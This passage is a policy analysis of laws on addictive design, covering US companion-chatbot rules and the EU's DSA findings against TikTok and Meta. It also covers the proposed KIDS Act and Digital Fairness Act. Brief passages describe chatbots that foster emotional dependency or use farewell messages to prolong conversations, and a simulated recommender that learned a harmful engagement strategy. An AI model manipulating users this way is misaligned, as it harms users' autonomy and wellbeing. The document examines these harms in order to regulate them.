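American laws on companion chatbots have so far required warnings more than they have restricted engagement tactics. California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, requires companies that know a user is a minor to remind that user at least every three hours to take a break. An earlier draft would also have required reasonable steps to stop chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals, but lawmakers removed that part. The reminder would not address the farewell messages that De Freitas and colleagues studied, because those work in conversations much shorter than three hours.

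New York also requires companion chatbots to remind users of any age, at least every three hours, that they aren't talking to a human. California has since gone further for teenagers. MLex's *Calif. restricts chatbots, bans teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (2026) reports that one of the 13 child-safety bills Newsom enacted in September 2026 limits teenagers' interactions with chatbots.

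## European and other laws on addictive design

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) already covers addictive design, although it never uses the term (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). Article 34 requires the largest online platforms, such as Instagram and TikTok, to assess the "systemic risks" of their services, and Article 35 requires them to reduce those risks. The European Commission, the EU's executive, counts harm from addictive design as one of these risks.

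Under this approach, the Commission only has to show that a company failed to look for a serious risk or did too little about it. It doesn't have to prove that a feature such as autoplay made a particular user ill, which is the hardest task in an American injury suit.

Article 28 also requires platforms, including smaller ones, to keep minors safe. Galissaire (2026) notes in *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU’s Digital Rulebook?* that the Commission's 2025 guidelines on this duty include switching off by default features that can contribute to excessive use.

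### The findings against TikTok and Meta

On February 6, 2026, the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok's addictive design breached the Digital Services Act (DSA), citing its infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalized recommender system. According to SCL's *European Commission says TikTok’s addictive design breaches DSA* (2026), the Commission pointed to research suggesting that constantly rewarding users with new content can lead to compulsive behavior and reduce self-control. It also accused TikTok of disregarding signs of compulsive use, including how long minors spent on the app at night and how often people opened it.

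TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, could face a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) cites a report that ByteDance hoped for as much as $186 billion in turnover in 2025, which would put the maximum fine at about $11 billion. TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" and promised to challenge them.

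The Commission reached a similar preliminary finding about Facebook and Instagram on July 10, naming the same four features. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026) lists the evidence: Meta's own risk assessments, internal data and documents, scientific research, and interviews with experts, including some in behavioral addiction. The Commission found that users could easily dismiss Meta's time-management tools, even those on by default for teenagers, and that the tools did not meaningfully reduce use. It also found that parental controls worked only for parents with enough time and technical skill.

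The Commission wants Meta to turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, introduce effective screen-time breaks, and make its recommender system "less engagement-oriented." Meta disagreed, saying the findings don't accurately reflect the steps it has taken to protect teens, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *European Commission issues preliminary finding*.

Published experiments support some of these demands better than others. Turning off autoplay reduced viewing on Netflix, but researchers don't know how much time infinite scroll adds. It is also unclear what would make a recommender less engagement-oriented. When Meta began ranking Reels partly by predicted survey answers, its formula relied less on behavior, but engagement rose.

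Both findings are preliminary. Meta can examine the Commission's files and reply in writing, and the Commission will consult a board of national regulators before it decides whether Meta broke the law. Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) calls the legal basis for the Meta finding "contestable" and argues that the finding's strategic and symbolic side explains it better.

### Two proposals from the autumn of 2026

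The Commission has since proposed two laws that deal directly with addictive design, the KIDS Act on September 17 and the Digital Fairness Act on November 11. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) observe in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* that these are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions. Neither is law yet, and both could change before the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, agree on them.

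Article 9 of the KIDS Act forbids social media and video-sharing platforms from using designs that are "intended or likely to encourage compulsive or excessive use by minors." Platforms would have to apply the protections to every user unless they had established that that user was over 18. Children under 13 generally couldn't have their own accounts. Those aged 13 and 14 could have a limited "mini account" that a parent supervises, and teenagers could open an ordinary account from 15.

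The Digital Fairness Act would replace the EU's main directive on unfair commercial practices. The introduction to the European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that the directive predates the "attention economy." Consumer law mostly protects people when they buy things, but someone scrolling through a free app isn't buying anything. According to *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026), the proposal therefore clarifies that continuing to use a service counts as a "transactional decision." Regulators could then treat pressure to keep scrolling much as they treat pressure to buy.

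The proposal would ban ten deceptive practices outright, including fake notifications and repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision. For features that can encourage compulsive or excessive use, Article 17 mostly requires an off switch. *欧盟围堵算法成瘾* (张, 2026), a Chinese newspaper article based on press reports of the draft, describes what adults could turn off.

| | KIDS Act, for minors | Digital Fairness Act, for adults |
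|---|---|---|
| Autoplay and endless feeds | Not allowed without meaningful breaks | Users can switch them off |
| Notifications | Not allowed if their purpose is to pull minors back | Users can switch off those unrelated to their own activity |
| Streaks and similar rewards | Not allowed if they pressure minors to return or lose benefits | Users can switch them off |
| Chatbots that simulate relationships | Not allowed if likely to create emotional dependency | Users can switch off features that use a simulated relationship to prolong use |

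The KIDS Act's rule on chatbots covers general-purpose assistants as well as companion apps. Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said chatbots could no longer act as "human friends" to minors. For adults, the switch to turn off this behavior would be simple enough on an assistant that is sometimes too friendly, but on a companion app the simulated relationship is the product, so turning it off might leave little to use.

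The Digital Fairness Act also has rules for AI agents that act on people's behalf. Sibony and colleagues leave open whether it would protect consumers well in that area.

The Commission could impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover for the most serious cross-border breaches of the Digital Fairness Act. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) adds that when national authorities handle cross-border cases, the maximum fine would have to be at least 4% of turnover in the countries concerned. The KIDS Act would instead extend existing powers under the DSA for platforms and under the EU's AI Act for chatbots, so platforms would presumably face the DSA's 6% limit.

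### What a regulator would have to prove

The words "intended or likely" in the KIDS Act let a regulator make its case by showing either what a company intended or what a feature was likely to do. Evidence of intent can come from the company's documents, such as teams' goals and the results that persuaded managers to launch a feature. But most such documents will show that the company wanted people to use its product more, as Zuckerberg's 2015 email did, not that it wanted them to lose control. An algorithm can also find a harmful strategy that nobody at the company had in mind, as Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulated recommender did. A law that required intent would not cover those cases, and it would give companies a reason not to find out why a feature works.

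To show that a feature is likely to encourage excessive use, a regulator needs evidence about its effects. Companies already have much of this evidence because they A/B test their features. But good features increase use too, so the regulator also needs a way to decide how much use is excessive.

One option is to compare how long people spend on a platform with how long they planned to spend. Suppose a platform asks a random sample of teenagers each afternoon how long they plan to spend on it that evening. On average, they plan on 55 minutes and spend 60. Autoplay raises their use to 80 minutes but leaves the plan at 55. Better recommendations also raise their use to 80 minutes, but raise the plan to 74. Both features add 20 minutes, so a test that measured only time wouldn't distinguish them. But teenagers exceed their plans by 25 minutes with autoplay and by 6 with better recommendations,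 compared with 5 when neither feature is added.

Plans are an imperfect standard, because teenagers may give the answer they think adults want, and because a feature that slowly led them to plan longer evenings would pass the test. A regulator could also ask how often people override limits they set for themselves, how many try to cut down and fail, and whether they sleep less when a feature is on.

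The signs of compulsive use in the TikTok case are weaker evidence. A 15-year-old who watches videos at one in the morning on a school night may well regret it, but someone who opens an app fifty times a day may be answering messages. A regulator who infers compulsion from a usage log goes beyond the evidence, just as a company does when it infers satisfaction from the same log. Still, the log is a good reason to investigate. A company that sees heavy use by children at night and doesn't look into the cause has done a poor risk assessment, which can itself breach the DSA.

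Dependence on a chatbot is harder to test for, because it may take time to develop. Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, asks how a company could test for it and where engagement ends and dependency begins. Kirk and colleagues' four-week experiment suggests testing over several weeks, since a one-week test could have missed how attachment to the warmer chatbots grew. But running such an experiment on children to see whether they become dependent would be hard to justify.

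Regulators could avoid many of these problems by checking for particular features. AK Europa's *Digital Fairness Act* describes a study that developed 55 questions for rating how addictive a platform might be, and found at least 40 "addiction-promoting" elements on both Instagram and TikTok. A checklist like this is easy to apply, but the number of features is a poor guide to harm. For example, Facebook users who got fewer notifications spent more time on the site.

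Some academics would focus on users' autonomy instead. The DSA Observatory's policy brief *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) proposes banning any design that systematically puts a company's commercial interests ahead of its users' autonomy. The ban would cover techniques that nobody has invented yet, but courts would have to decide when persuasion has taken away someone's autonomy, which usage logs don't record.

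### Who has to find the switch

Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), a policy adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, objects in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that an off switch leaves users to protect themselves. She fears a repeat of cookie banners, which annoyed people so much that their frustration became an argument for weakening privacy law. The Commission considered turning these features off by default for everyone, but rejected this partly because it might disrupt business models and the consumer experience. In its consultation, 58% of the people who supported EU action on addictive design wanted consumers to opt in to such features.

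Meta's experience with hidden like counts suggests that she is right that the default matters. Suppose people treated autoplay the same way, with 0.72% turning it off themselves and 35% leaving it off when that was the default, and that going without it saved each person 21 minutes a day, as it did on Netflix. An off switch that users had to find would then reduce average viewing by about 9 seconds a day, while turning autoplay off by default would reduce it by about 7 minutes. Like counts and autoplay are different features, so these numbers are only illustrative.

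The Commission's two positions are also hard to reconcile. In July, it wanted Meta to turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, but in November it proposed only a way for adults to turn them off. It could argue that the largest platforms pose greater risks and should meet a stricter standard.

Adults could choose to use these features or not under either default, as long as the switch was easy to find. The default would determine which users had to make the effort to change the setting. Companies might still call a default of "off" paternalistic, and many adults like these features. In the Netflix experiment, about half of those who had turned autoplay off planned to turn it back on.

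The Digital Fairness Act also leaves some legal questions open. Sibony and colleagues welcome many of its ideas but say parts of the text need clarification. Domínguez de Olazábal asks whether an addictive feature could still be illegal under the general ban on manipulative design if users can turn it off. If not, companies might use the off switch as a defense. Galissaire adds that the same feature may fall under the DSA, the KIDS Act, the AI Act and consumer law, so authorities would have to coordinate.

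The think tank ITIF (2026) rejects the category of addictive design as "made-up." It says that no clinical evidence shows these features cause addiction, and that a law against "compulsive" or "excessive" use could apply to books and television. The first point is a better argument against the word "addictive" than against regulation, because people can regularly spend longer on an app than they meant to without having a disorder. The second point is stronger, because a regulator needs a principled reason to restrict apps but not novels, which can also keep people up all night. One possible reason is that a book doesn't observe its reader and adjust the next chapter to keep her reading.

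Before the proposal appeared, Apple, Google and TikTok argued that EU law already deals with these harms, according to the European Policy Centre's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth*. The cases against TikTok and Meta partly support their argument. But the DSA requires only the largest services to assess systemic risks, and the KIDS Act would extend protection to chatbots and games that the DSA's rules for platforms don't cover.

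The Commission estimates that the Digital Fairness Act would benefit consumers by €13.7 billion a year, including the value of time saved, and cost businesses €678 million. These figures cover the whole law, including its rules on pricing and deceptive design. Valuing the time that addictive features waste also requires deciding which hours users would rather have spent doing something else.

### Setting a minimum age

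Australia restricts who can use social media rather than how companies design it. Since December 2025, platforms such as Facebook and Instagram have had to take "reasonable steps" to stop people under 16 from creating accounts. 张 reports that Britain plans a similar ban, which still needs Parliament's approval. France's parliament passed a ban for under-15s in July 2026, but the Constitutional Council blocked it over concerns about free expression, privacy and age checks.

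An age limit doesn't require a definition of compulsion, and a regulator can test it by checking how many younger children still have accounts. But it treats a child who would watch for ten minutes a day the same as one who would watch for six hours. It also doesn't change the feed a teenager sees when she opens her first account at 16.
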